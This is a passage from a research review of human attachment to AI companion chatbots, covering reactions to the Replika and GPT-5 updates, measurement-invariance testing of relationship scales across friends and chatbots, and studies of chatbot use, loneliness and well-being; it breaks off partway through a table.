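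Testing this requires separate questions about receiving and giving care. "I feel uneasy when I can't reach [Name]" concerns the user's need, whereas "I feel guilty when I leave [Name] alone" concerns the chatbot's apparent need. An attachment score that combines them can't show which need keeps the user in the conversation.

Caregiving also occurs outside experiments, though it may be less common than seeking comfort. Only four of Chen and colleagues' 52 interviewees described responding to the AI's moods, for example by comforting it. Five described feelings such as guilt over neglecting it or anger during a disagreement, while 20 confided in it when distressed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) identifies AI companions' tendency to make users feel protective of them as a possible source of harm, but presents its causes and effects as hypotheses for others to test.

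### Reactions to loss

An unexpected product change lets researchers observe separation distress without deliberately causing it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied one such change in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to join in now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the earlier version.

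De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They propose that users felt they had lost the original companion, even though the app still worked and the character kept its name. They call this identity discontinuity. A comparable case in a human relationship would be a partner suddenly becoming cold and rejecting.

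In later work summarized by De Freitas, the researchers compared Replika users' reaction to the change in their app with ChatGPT users' reaction when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in 2025. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health, and more often wrote that their companion's personality had gone completely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to show poor mental health and to want the old version back.

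The two updates also differed in content, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using a companion app. Replika removed a form of intimacy and replaced it with what felt like rejection, while OpenAI replaced a general-purpose model. The link between distress and describing the chatbot as an attachment figure is more informative because it appeared among users of both products. But people who write emotionally may be more likely both to call a chatbot a partner and to describe their distress. People who post on Reddit are also not typical users.

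The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their Replika, and how they would feel about losing other things. Users expected to mourn their Replika more than an app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Only a pet ranked higher. But they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing the other technologies. This contrast is some of the best evidence that the reaction is not ordinary customer disappointment, because a general tendency to exaggerate the loss of Replika should have raised both ratings.

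The word "mourning" may have contributed to the gap, though, because people rarely use it about a car, even one they would miss a lot. People can also mispredict how they will feel about a loss. A follow-up should ask about concrete reactions, such as crying, losing sleep or rereading old conversations, and include a friend among the possible losses.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes research by Banks on the shutdown of the chatbot Soulmate, in which users moved between seeing the shutdown as the end of a product, a breakup and a death. The paper's own analysis of five Reddit communities found that intense grief tended to occur among users who saw their companion as very human-like. Users who thought a change was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, and those who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs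 of closure.

The scale of this grief is less certain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention more than 80,000 posts about endings. In a random sample of 500 readable posts, 10% were about endings, which implies about 31,000 of the 307,717 readable posts. The 80,000 figure is close to 10% of all 830,448 posts, including deleted and empty ones. Neither figure measures how many people grieved, because one person can post many times and some posts describe endings that users chose.

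### Grief, habit, dependence or anger

A user who writes "I can't cope without it" after an update may be grieving for a companion, or may have lost a routine, a way of managing stress or a feature they paid for. These explanations predict different reactions to a replacement.

| Explanation | What should reduce the distress | How to recognize it in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Grief for a figure | The return of that particular companion | Longing continues after the user gets an equally capable replacement |
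| Habit | A similar activity at the usual time | Unease is greatest at the times when the user normally talked to the chatbot |
| Dependence | Another source that meets the same need | Distress is greatest among people with few alternatives and falls when they find one |
| Anger at a changed product | A refund, an apology or the restored feature | Complaints are mainly about the company, and users with no personal bond are equally upset |

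More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Dependence is especially hard to separate from attachment because people also depend on attachment figures for comfort. Unlike an attached person, who wants a particular figure, a dependent person may accept anything that works equally well.

Anger at the company was part of the reaction to Replika's update, but it does not easily explain why sadness and longing were more common among people who regarded the chatbot as an attachment figure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote the case of a married man who deleted an app because he was spending too much time in a role-play with a female knight. He felt empty afterwards, although he knew that she was "just lines of code". Anger at a changed product can't explain this, because the company had changed nothing. Habit and dependence remain possible explanations.

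Restoring the old version of Replika does not settle the question either, because users got back the feature and the companion's earlier behaviour at the same time. De Freitas and colleagues suggest a more useful test, since adding a feature could also cause mourning if it made the companion seem like someone else. A user who grieved after such an update would not have lost any function, so anger over a missing feature would be a less likely explanation.

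Grief for a particular companion is the most plausible explanation for at least some of the distress among committed Replika users. The evidence for grief is weaker among ChatGPT users, many of whom may have been annoyed that a tool they relied on had changed. To separate these explanations, a researcher could recruit users of both products before the next major update and measure their bond with the chatbot, their routines and their other sources of support. After the update, the researcher could randomly offer some users the old personality with fewer features and others a new personality with every feature. Users who miss a companion should prefer the old personality even if it can do less.

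## Testing whether scores for people and chatbots can be compared

A chatbot can get a higher closeness score than a friend because the user feels closer to it, or because some items are easier to agree with when they are about a chatbot. Comparing average scores can't show which explanation is correct. Masterson and colleagues changed "partner" to "chatbot" in their satisfaction survey but reported no test of whether the items worked the same way for both, which is called measurement invariance. The Replika survey can't be used to test this because it measured closeness, satisfaction and support with one item each, and the test requires several items per construct.

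### The item equation

Factor analysis treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

If the construct is closeness, the loading is how much the answer rises when closeness rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when closeness is zero, and researchers often set zero at one group's average. Error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

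An item is invariant if it has the same intercept and loading for friends and chatbots, so two equally close relationships get the same answer on average. *Assessing Statistical Anxiety Among Online and Traditional Students* explains that without invariance, people with the same factor score answer the item differently.

The item "[Name] is there when I need them" could fail the comparability test in two ways. Because a chatbot is always available, people may agree with the item more strongly when rating a chatbot than when rating a friend they feel equally close to, which raises the intercept. If nearly all chatbot users choose the top answer whether or not they feel close to the chatbot, the loading also falls.

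### The configural, metric and scalar steps

To test invariance, a researcher fits a series of models to people's answers about both humans and chatbots. Each model requires more parts of the equation relating answers to what the scale measures to be the same for both, and the researcher checks whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

| Step | What the researcher holds equal | What a pass allows | How a failure might look |
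|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Going on to the next step | Fun and comfort are separate factors for friends but one factor for chatbots |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing associations, such as the link between closeness and loneliness | An item rises with closeness to a friend but is high for every chatbot |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average closeness | Chatbot users agree with an item more than equally close friends do |
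| Residual | Also the error variances | Comparing how precisely the items measure each target | Answers about chatbots are noisier |

If the same items do not load on the same factors, the constructs differ between groups, according to *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats*. A failure at the metric step is a narrower problem, which *Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults* treats as a sign that the groups give particular items different meanings. Researchers can then identify those items.

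Sources disagree on whether the residual step is necessary. *Assessing Statistical Anxiety* requires all four steps before anyone compares factor averages, while *Parental psychological control and children's self-esteem* requires only scalar invariance to compare averages and metric invariance to compare associations. The less strict rule makes more sense for factor averages, because the model already separates error from the construct.

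### How much worse the fit can get

Researchers can test the difference in chi-square between two models, but in a large sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Most therefore also look at the change in fit indices. Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed in 2002 that the CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Fang Fang Chen published a fuller set of limits in 2007. *Parental psychological control* applies them as a fall of less than 0.01 in the CFI and a rise of less than 0.015 in the RMSEA. *Parental Psychosocial Flourishing and Adolescents’ Charitable Giving Intention* adds limits for the SRMR, which measures the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. The SRMR may rise by up to 0.030 at the metric step but only 0.010 at the scalar step. For small samples, Chen suggested stricter limits, including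 a maximum fall of 0.005 in the CFI.

The limits a study used are worth checking. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale*, which tested a questionnaire about mental health chatbots, gives the SRMR limits as 0.30 and 0.10, ten times the usual 0.030 and 0.010. Its SRMR changes ranged from 0.006 to 0.027. Under the usual limits, a change of 0.027 is acceptable at the metric step but too large at the scalar step.

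Small changes in fit are also not enough if the configural model, the first one tested, fits poorly. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have long neglected to test this model properly. For the scale in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), the CFI never fell by more than 0.002 at any step, well within the limit, but it started between 0.896 and 0.905, around the lowest values researchers usually accept. Equal loadings are weak evidence that scores can be compared when the model itself is doubtful. A chatbot study should report the configural fit separately for each target, since a good fit for friends can hide a bad one for chatbots.

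### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people rate a friend and 100 others rate a chatbot on four closeness items, from 1 to 7. In this invented example, the two groups feel equally close on average, but the two items about availability have intercepts 0.8 higher for the chatbot. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that a person can text an AI at 2 a.m. and get a long reply, which could explain such a difference.

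| Item | Friend | Chatbot | Actual gap | Gap in the scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel close to [Name]" | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| "[Name] matters to me" | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| "[Name] is there when I need them" | 4.8 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "I can talk to [Name] whenever I want" | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that people feel closer to chatbots. When the loadings are the same for both targets, the gap between two scale averages has two sources:

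gap in averages = average gap in intercepts + average loading × gap in closeness

Here the whole gap of 0.4 comes from the intercepts, and the gap in closeness is zero.

To see how the test detects this, suppose every loading is 1 and closeness and error both have a standard deviation of 1, so any two items correlate at 0.5. The data pass the configural and metric steps because the items form one factor with the same loadings for both targets. The scalar model then holds the intercepts equal, so only a difference in closeness can produce a gap, and with equal loadings that gap must be the same on every item. The best compromise is a gap of 0.4, which is too large for the first two items and too small for the last two.

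The fit therefore gets much worse. Chi-square is expected to rise by about 34 for three extra degrees of freedom, and any rise above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. The CFI falls by about 0.13, far more than the limit of 0.01.

The test can miss smaller differences. If the two intercepts were only 0.2 higher for the chatbot, the CFI would fall by about 0.009 and the scale would pass, but the chatbot's average would still be 0.1 too high. A gap of 0.1 between a friend and a chatbot may therefore not reflect a difference in closeness, even if the scale passes.

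### What partial invariance allows

When only some items fail, a researcher can let those items' intercepts differ and keep the others equal, which is called partial invariance. In the example, the model would then estimate the gap in closeness from the first two items alone and correctly find no gap. The researcher has to report this estimate instead of the four-item averages, which still contain the error.

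But the data can't show which two items to free. If the researcher frees the intercepts of the first two items instead, the model fits equally well and estimates closeness to be 0.8 points higher for the chatbot. The researcher therefore needs reasons from outside the model to choose between them. Ong's point about availability is one reason to suspect the last two items, and cognitive interviews could provide others. Researchers should name the suspect items before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever version gives the answer they prefer.

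Researchers have no settled rule for how many items can fail. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* follows the suggestion that two items per factor with equal intercepts are enough, and cites a simulation in which comparisons could be unbiased even when up to 80% of items were not invariant. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* uses a limit of 20%. In that study, a memory test failed the scalar step because the CFI fell by 0.043, and the researchers had to free 6 of 27 intercepts (22%). The invented closeness scale would satisfy the two-item rule and fail the 20% rule, but neither rule helps if the researcher frees the wrong items.

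Newer methods do not require exact equality between groups. *Bullying in Middle School* mentions approximate invariance, which tolerates small differences between groups, and alignment, which looks for a solution where most items are nearly the same and a few differ a lot. Alignment would have trouble with the closeness scale because the items are split evenly between two solutions. It would work better on a longer scale with only two items about availability.

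A failure can also be too small to matter. In *The Functionality Appreciation Scale (FAS)*, which compared women with eating disorders and a community sample, one of seven items was mainly responsible for a scalar failure. Removing it raised the clinical sample's average from 3.29 to 3.33 and left the community average at 4.26. The gap was almost one point either way, so the researchers kept the item. Chatbot studies should likewise report the comparison with and without the suspect items.

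### Different people or the same people

In the invented example, one group answered about people and another about chatbots. This avoids the problems noted earlier with asking the same people about both, but the groups themselves may differ in ways that affect their answers. If chatbot users are lonelier than the comparison group and apply the word "close" more readily, the item's intercept will be higher for chatbots even though the difference comes from the respondents.

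Researchers can have both groups also rate the same kind of person, such as a sibling, to help determine whether a difference in intercepts comes from the respondents or from whom or what they are rating. If "I feel close to [Name]" has a higher intercept among chatbot users even for siblings, the difference is at least partly due to the respondents. If the intercept is higher only for the chatbot, the difference is more likely due to the target.

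When the same people rate both a friend and a chatbot, their habits in using the scale largely cancel out. To analyze these ratings, a researcher fits one model with two factors, closeness to the friend and closeness to the chatbot, and holds the loadings and then the intercepts equal across the two. The usual multi-group model is unsuitable because it assumes that each group consists of separate people, and here the same respondents would be entered twice.

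The model must also allow each item's errors to correlate across the two targets. Someone who dislikes the phrase "matters to me" will give it a low rating for both targets, however close they feel to either. *Parental psychological control* deals with a similar problem in repeated surveys by letting the errors for the same set of items correlate from one wave to the next. Without these correlations, a reaction to wording would be counted as a link between relationships. Suppose that closeness to a friend and closeness to a chatbot correlate at 0.2, and that each item's errors correlate at 0.4 across the two targets. With the loadings and variances of the invented example, a model without correlated errors would estimate the correlation in closeness at about 0.3.

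Correlated errors also make the same-person design more efficient. With groups of 50, the size that Masterson and colleagues used, a chi-square test on the invented scale would detect the intercept difference of 0.8 more than 90% of the time, but a difference of 0.3 only about 20% of the time. To detect 0.3 with 80% power, a study would need about 240 people in each group, or 480 in total. If the same people rated both targets, with errors correlated at 0.4, about 145 people would be enough.

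Those savings depend on the first rating not changing the second. After describing a friend who forgot their birthday, a person may rate the chatbot more highly for always being there, which would raise scores on the availability items more than on the others. The result would look like a failure of scalar invariance caused by the chatbot. Researchers should therefore randomize which target comes first and test whether the intercepts differ between the two orders. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a survey of ChatGPT and Replika users, randomized the order of its sections and of the scales within them. This spreads order effects across questionnaires but does not address the order of targets, since each version of the survey was about one chatbot.

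Researchers should also use the same survey format for questions about people and chatbots. Zavala-Rojas et al., in *Measurement Invariance of Survey Data*, treat even in-person and video interviews as groups that need an invariance test before researchers analyze them together. If a study interviewed people about their friends but sent them an online form about their chatbot, the change in format could also cause a difference in scores.

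Neither design solves the problem of self-selected users. *Digital Companionship* recruited some of its participants from social media groups for users of each chatbot. Such participants may give a chatbot 6 or 7 on nearly every item. Their answers then can hardly rise with closeness, so loadings shrink and the metric step may fail even if the items mean the same thing for people and chatbots. A scale that passes among enthusiasts may also fail among people who use ChatGPT mainly for work.

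The study of online intelligence tests compared supervised test takers with two unsupervised groups, one randomly assigned and one self-selected. A chatbot study could likewise compare people assigned to use a companion app with people who had already chosen one. If an item works differently in the two groups, the difference may come from self-selection or from experience with the app. Repeating the test after the assigned group has used the app for some months would help separate these explanations.

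### What researchers have tested so far

No published study seems to have tested whether a relationship scale is invariant, meaning that it works the same way, when people rate a chatbot and when they rate a person. The available tests mostly compare groups of users who rate the same thing. The scale for students' reliance on generative AI was invariant across gender, field of study and whether a student was the first in the family to attend university. The mental health chatbot scale was also tested across gender, age and daily use. These results support comparing, say, men's and women's ratings of AI, but not ratings of AI with ratings of people. The Love Attitudes Scale toward AI can't be tested against its human counterpart because Li and colleagues wrote new items for it, which they accept prevents direct comparison. Scales that only replaced "partner" with "AI" could be tested, since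 their items are otherwise the same.

The closest precedent is a study of online therapy by Luo and colleagues (2022), *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*. Working alliance combines a patient's bond with a therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. The study analyzed data from 145 highly educated adults with mild symptoms of anxiety, stress or depression, who used a self-help program called MyCompass for seven weeks. Of these, 57 were randomly assigned to use the program alone, 44 to use it with text messages from a clinician, and 44 to use it with video messages from a clinician.

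Luo and colleagues note that earlier researchers often just replaced "clinician" with "program", which produced items such as "the program seems bored or impatient with me". Luo and colleagues instead used four items that experts and users had already judged relevant to online programs. The items covered feeling friendly toward the program, having confidence in it, being able to express thoughts and feelings to it, and finding it supportive.

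The items passed the scalar step. Between the metric and scalar models, chi-square rose by 7.2 in the first week and 9.0 in the last, with eight extra degrees of freedom each time, and neither rise was significant. Overall fit was less convincing in the last week, when the RMSEA was 0.13 for the configural model and 0.10 for the scalar model, both above the study's limit of 0.08. The groups were also so small that the test could have missed moderate differences.

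More importantly for chatbots, all three groups rated "the program", so the study does not compare ratings of a clinician with ratings of software. Luo and colleagues say this comparison needs more research. The study does suggest that having a clinician in the background does not change how people use these four items.

They also found that alliance predicted outcomes mainly in the video group. In that group, people with a stronger initial alliance had less depression and less difficulty in daily life a month after treatment, and those whose alliance grew faster worried less. Alliance predicted almost nothing in the other groups. This contrast is uncertain because they estimated 36 such associations, and about two would be significant by chance. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. If the contrast is real, scores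 can be comparable between groups and still differ in what they predict.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) tested invariance across people's ratings of AI in three areas of use. The researchers had to free one intercept, so they reached only partial scalar invariance. If an item's intercept can differ between uses of AI, it is at least as likely to differ between a friend and a chatbot.

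Stein, Breves and Anders (2022), in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, showed 179 people either a human influencer or a digitally created one and found no significant difference in viewers' parasocial responses. Comparing average scores in this way depends on invariance. If viewers felt less connected to the virtual influencer but found some items easier to agree with, the two effects could cancel out and produce equal scores. The virtual influencer was also not a chatbot with which viewers had an ongoing relationship.

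### What passing or failing can prove

*Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) treats invariance as a question of whether researchers can compare factor averages meaningfully. Some methodologists object that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for such comparisons, let alone for showing that a word means the same thing to everyone. Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argued in 2023 that valid comparisons between groups do not require it.

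The invented example supports part of the objection. The scale failed the scalar step even though closeness meant the same thing for friends and chatbots and people felt equally close to both. Failing that step therefore doesn't prove that the construct differs between friends and chatbots.

Freeing an item can also remove a real difference. If availability is part of what closeness means, then a chatbot that is always there offers more closeness, and the original gap of 0.4 is partly real. The higher ratings count as bias only because the researcher chose to define closeness by the other two items. Reporting availability separately, like one of Weiss's provisions, would avoid this choice.

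A scale can also pass an invariance test when its scores aren't comparable. If all four intercepts had been 0.8 higher for the chatbot, the scalar model would have fitted perfectly, because the gap would have been the same on every item, and the whole 0.8 would have appeared as a difference in closeness. The test can detect errors that differ between items, but not an error that all the items share. Chatbot users could produce such an error by rating everything generously because they enjoy the product or want to defend it.

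*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared real people's answers to a questionnaire about anxiety over AI with those of respondents simulated by language models. The questionnaire passed the scalar step between the two sets of answers, with the CFI falling by only 0.006 and 0.007. Passing this step does not show that the simulated respondents were anxious in the way the real ones were, because the test examines only the pattern of answers, which the models had reproduced.

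Defenders of invariance testing can accept all this and still require the test, because it is only meant to show whether a difference in scores is consistent with a difference on one common factor, not whether two relationships feel the same. If it isn't consistent, researchers learn which items to examine and can stop presenting the raw difference as a difference in closeness. Researchers who skip the test and compare raw averages are still assuming that the item intercepts are equal or that their differences cancel out.

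The reply is convincing for comparisons of averages, but it doesn't establish what the common factor represents. A four-item scale could pass every step because people answered all the items according to how much they liked the friend or chatbot. Adding items about other constructs can help rule this out, and cognitive interviews can show whether people had the same reasons for giving the same rating.

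## Checking scores against behaviour and well-being

People who have more companionship with friends and partners tend to be happier and less lonely. If a scale measures the same thing when people rate a chatbot, its scores should predict similar outcomes. The scores may not predict them even if the scale passes every invariance test.

The most direct test would ask people to rate a friend and a chatbot on the same companionship scale, then measure their loneliness again some months later:

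later loneliness = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × loneliness now + *b*₂ × friend score + *b*₃ × chatbot score

If company from a chatbot works like company from a friend, *b*₂ and *b*₃ should both be negative and similar in size. The two coefficients can be compared only if the scale passes the metric step for friends and chatbots. No published study seems to have run this test. Scores on Banks's companionship scale had little or no association with loneliness, but respondents rated only a chatbot and answered once. Most other researchers have studied how much people use chatbots or why they use them, rather than how much companionship they report.

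### The human benchmark

In a 2010 meta-analysis of 148 studies, Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found that people with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving the follow-up period. Chatbot studies are too short to look for an effect on survival, so researchers measure loneliness and well-being instead. Some also record participants' contact with people, so they can compare it with chatbot use in the same study.

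*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to user-created characters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) questioned users of the same site twice, about a year apart. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. In the experiment described in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Ruo-Ning Li, 2025), new university students texted either a fellow student or a chatbot for two weeks, or kept a short journal. 404 Media reported in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student.

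| Study | Outcome | Human contact | Chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 survey | Well-being, from 1 to 7 | 0.49 points higher (0.41 to 0.56) for each standard deviation (SD) more close ties | 0.22 points lower (0.00 to 0.44) if companionship is the main purpose |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 follow-up | Well-being, in SDs | 0.14 higher (0.08 to 0.21) for each SD more time with people in person | 0.06 lower for each SD more intense use, not significant |
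| Liu and colleagues | Loneliness, in SDs | 0.32 lower for each SD larger social network | 0.06 higher for each SD longer sessions, not significant |
| Li | Loneliness after two weeks | About 9% lower than at the start | No lower than in the journal group |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. In each study, human contact was associated with better outcomes, but chatbot use was not. The 2025 survey describes its coefficients as standardized, but the intercepts are about 4.5, so well-being was left on its original scale. Based on the item statistics in the follow-up, the standard deviation of well-being was probably about 1.3 points, which makes 0.49 points a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

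These are imperfect benchmarks for companionship. In the Character.AI survey, close ties are friends and relatives the respondent can discuss private matters with, so they are closer to a measure of support than of shared enjoyment. Three of the six items in the well-being score are also about relationships (loneliness, social support and belonging), so someone with many confidants would score higher almost by definition. Better benchmarks would be a companionship score for a friend and an outcome measure that doesn't mention other people, such as general mood.

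### Three ways to count companionship users

A researcher who wants to compare companionship users with other people first has to decide who they are. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with Character.AI users and got very different answers:

- **Main purpose.** When respondents had to choose companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity, 11.8% chose companionship.
- **Own description.** When they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".
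- **Chat logs.** Of the 237 people who donated conversations, 92.9% had at least one that a language model classified as companionship.

The figures differ partly because each rule is easier to satisfy than the one before. Someone who uses Character.AI mostly for entertainment and sometimes for company counts under the second and third rules but not the first. Liu and colleagues also got a low figure by asking respondents why they started using a companion chatbot. Companionship made up 12% of the reasons given.

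The rule for chat logs is especially broad because it counts anyone with a single session about companionship. Donors supplied about 20 sessions each on average. If each session independently had only a 12.5% chance of being about companionship, 93% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one. The actual share of such sessions was much higher, since emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of donated sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%. But donors chose which conversations to share, so these figures may not reflect their usual habits. Reporting the share of each person's sessions that were about companionship would be more informative.

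One of the published figures must also be wrong. The paper reports that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but that only 47.8% of those who did not name companionship as their main purpose had one. Both figures can be right only if at least 86% of donors named companionship as their main purpose, compared with 11.8% of the whole sample. The 47.8% figure is probably the mistake, because about 80% of donors who mainly wanted entertainment had conversations involving emotional support.

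Zhang and colleagues define companionship as emotional or interpersonal engagement and treat entertainment as a separate purpose. This nearly reverses Rook's usage, in which companionship means shared enjoyment. A user who invents comic stories with a character every evening would probably choose entertainment, while one who opens the app only when upset might choose companionship. The survey's well-being results therefore concern relational use, much of it support, rather than shared enjoyment.

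### Well-being among Character.AI users

All three measures of companionship use were associated with lower well-being. Among people who used chatbots equally intensely, those who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 points lower on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). Those who described the chatbot in companionship terms scored 0.32 points lower (0.17 to 0.47). In the chat logs, people with a larger share of companionship sessions had lower well-being (coefficient −0.27, interval −0.46 to −0.09). This agreement is useful because the logs do not depend on how people describe themselves.

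More intense use, however, was associated with higher well-being in the two analyses of survey answers (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Only one of the seven items in the intensity score is about hours, while others are about whether respondents are proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. A generally cheerful and enthusiastic person could therefore score high on both intensity and well-being.

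This affects the result for companionship too. The 0.48-point gap is between people who are equally enthusiastic about chatbots. When Zhang and colleagues left out intensity and adjusted for the number of close ties instead, the gap was 0.22 points and the interval only just excluded zero. Neither figure is the one correct answer, but a reader who sees only the larger one would overestimate how well the survey supports it.

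Companionship use had a stronger negative association with well-being among people who used chatbots intensely or disclosed a lot to them. These patterns were significant only when companionship use was measured by main purpose, which covers about 130 companionship users. The analysis of people's own descriptions found neither pattern. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, two of the researchers suggest that disclosure may not help because a chatbot can't share personal information in return. That is plausible, but people in distress also have more to disclose. The donated conversations with the most disclosure often concerned emotional distress, and 18% of them mentioned suicidal thoughts.

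Zhang and colleagues also used the survey to test whether chatbots help people who have few close ties. If they did, the gap in well-being between people with small and large networks should have been narrower among companionship users. The researchers found no sign of this and concluded that any such effect was too small to matter. But their interval for the benefit of each additional standard deviation of close ties runs from 0.14 points smaller to 0.28 points larger for companionship users than for others. With so few companionship users, the survey can't rule out that chatbots partly make up for a small network.

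### The follow-up a year later

The 2026 follow-up began with 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439 answered again after an average of 12 months. Zhang and colleagues recruited them the same way as the earlier survey's respondents, and many are probably the same people, so the follow-up is not an independent replication.

A relationship score should help predict who stays in the relationship. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the chatbots. Naming companionship as the main purpose at the start, rather than entertainment or information, did not predict who continued (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.81 to 1.31), but the odds of continuing nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity.

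The main result on well-being is an indirect association. People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who used them intensely a year later had slightly lower well-being. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the size of the path:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03 standard deviations

The confidence interval runs from −0.07 to just below zero. The paths for companionship in people's own descriptions and for self-disclosure were both −0.02, with intervals that also barely excluded zero. The path for the question about main purpose was −0.01 and not significant. Intensity, companionship and disclosure at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later once the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use.

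Zhang and colleagues then tested whether less contact with people could explain the link. More intense users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being, which gives a path of about −0.02 (interval −0.05 to −0.01). They call this social displacement, meaning that chatbots replace time with people.

The data fit that explanation but can't establish it. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so nobody knows whether it had fallen. They also measured later chatbot use and later well-being in that survey. Someone who became depressed between the surveys might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot more, which would produce the same associations even if the chatbot had no effect. Their model of in-person time did not adjust for earlier well-being, so people who were already unhappy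 and isolated at the start could also contribute to the association.

Only 37% of the original respondents returned, mainly because many had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned tended to have lower well-being and less intense use at the start. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but it depends on a correct model of why people dropped out. Adding a third survey, and measuring in-person time in all three, would show whether chatbot use rises before or after contact with people falls.

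### Short-term relief and lasting loneliness

Experiments avoid much of this difficulty because they randomly assign who uses a chatbot. In the experiments De Freitas cites, a conversation with an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as one with a stranger. Li's trial tested whether such relief builds up over time.

Li randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some wrote a single sentence about their day, some texted another student from the study, and some texted Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to listen, validate feelings and express care. Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) reports that students in both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day and had fewer negative feelings just after texting. But only the students who texted each other were less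 lonely after two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Li had expected the chatbot to help about as much as texting another student.

The researchers found that Sam's messages showed more empathy and engagement than the human partners' did, so a lack of warmth does not explain why the chatbot failed. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. This fits the argument that people benefit from giving support as well as receiving it, although the trial did not test that separately. A fellow student can also suggest lunch or invite someone to a party. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end, while very few in the chatbot group kept talking to Sam.

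The human pairs also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which gave them an advantage. A fairer comparison would keep the pairs apart or give the chatbot group a similar meeting with another person. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so their loneliness could not fall much. The result may not hold for a housebound person with nobody to text.

The chatbot seems to have briefly lifted students' mood, as Rook expected companionship to do, but it did not change how they felt about their relationships in general. Researchers who measure only mood after each conversation could therefore conclude that chatbot company works like human company, but they would conclude the opposite if they measured loneliness after two weeks.

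Other trials have found different longer-term effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports the 21-day trial mentioned earlier, in which a chatbot had no overall effect on social health. PsyPost describes a study in which people who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, although the groups had started out similar. Teachers were also encouraged to communicate more with participants during that study. If they did so more in one group than in the other, Replika may not explain the whole difference.

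### Liking, wanting and benefit

People who enjoy a good friend's company usually also want to see that friend again and feel better for the time together. To test whether the same is true of chatbots, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran the trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

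The researchers controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the language model's internal activity. Adding it made the chatbot warmer and more likely to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal. They randomised which of five strengths they used, whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

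| What Kirk and colleagues measured | Warmer versions compared with colder ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Liking: how engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100 | 7.4 points higher | The advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
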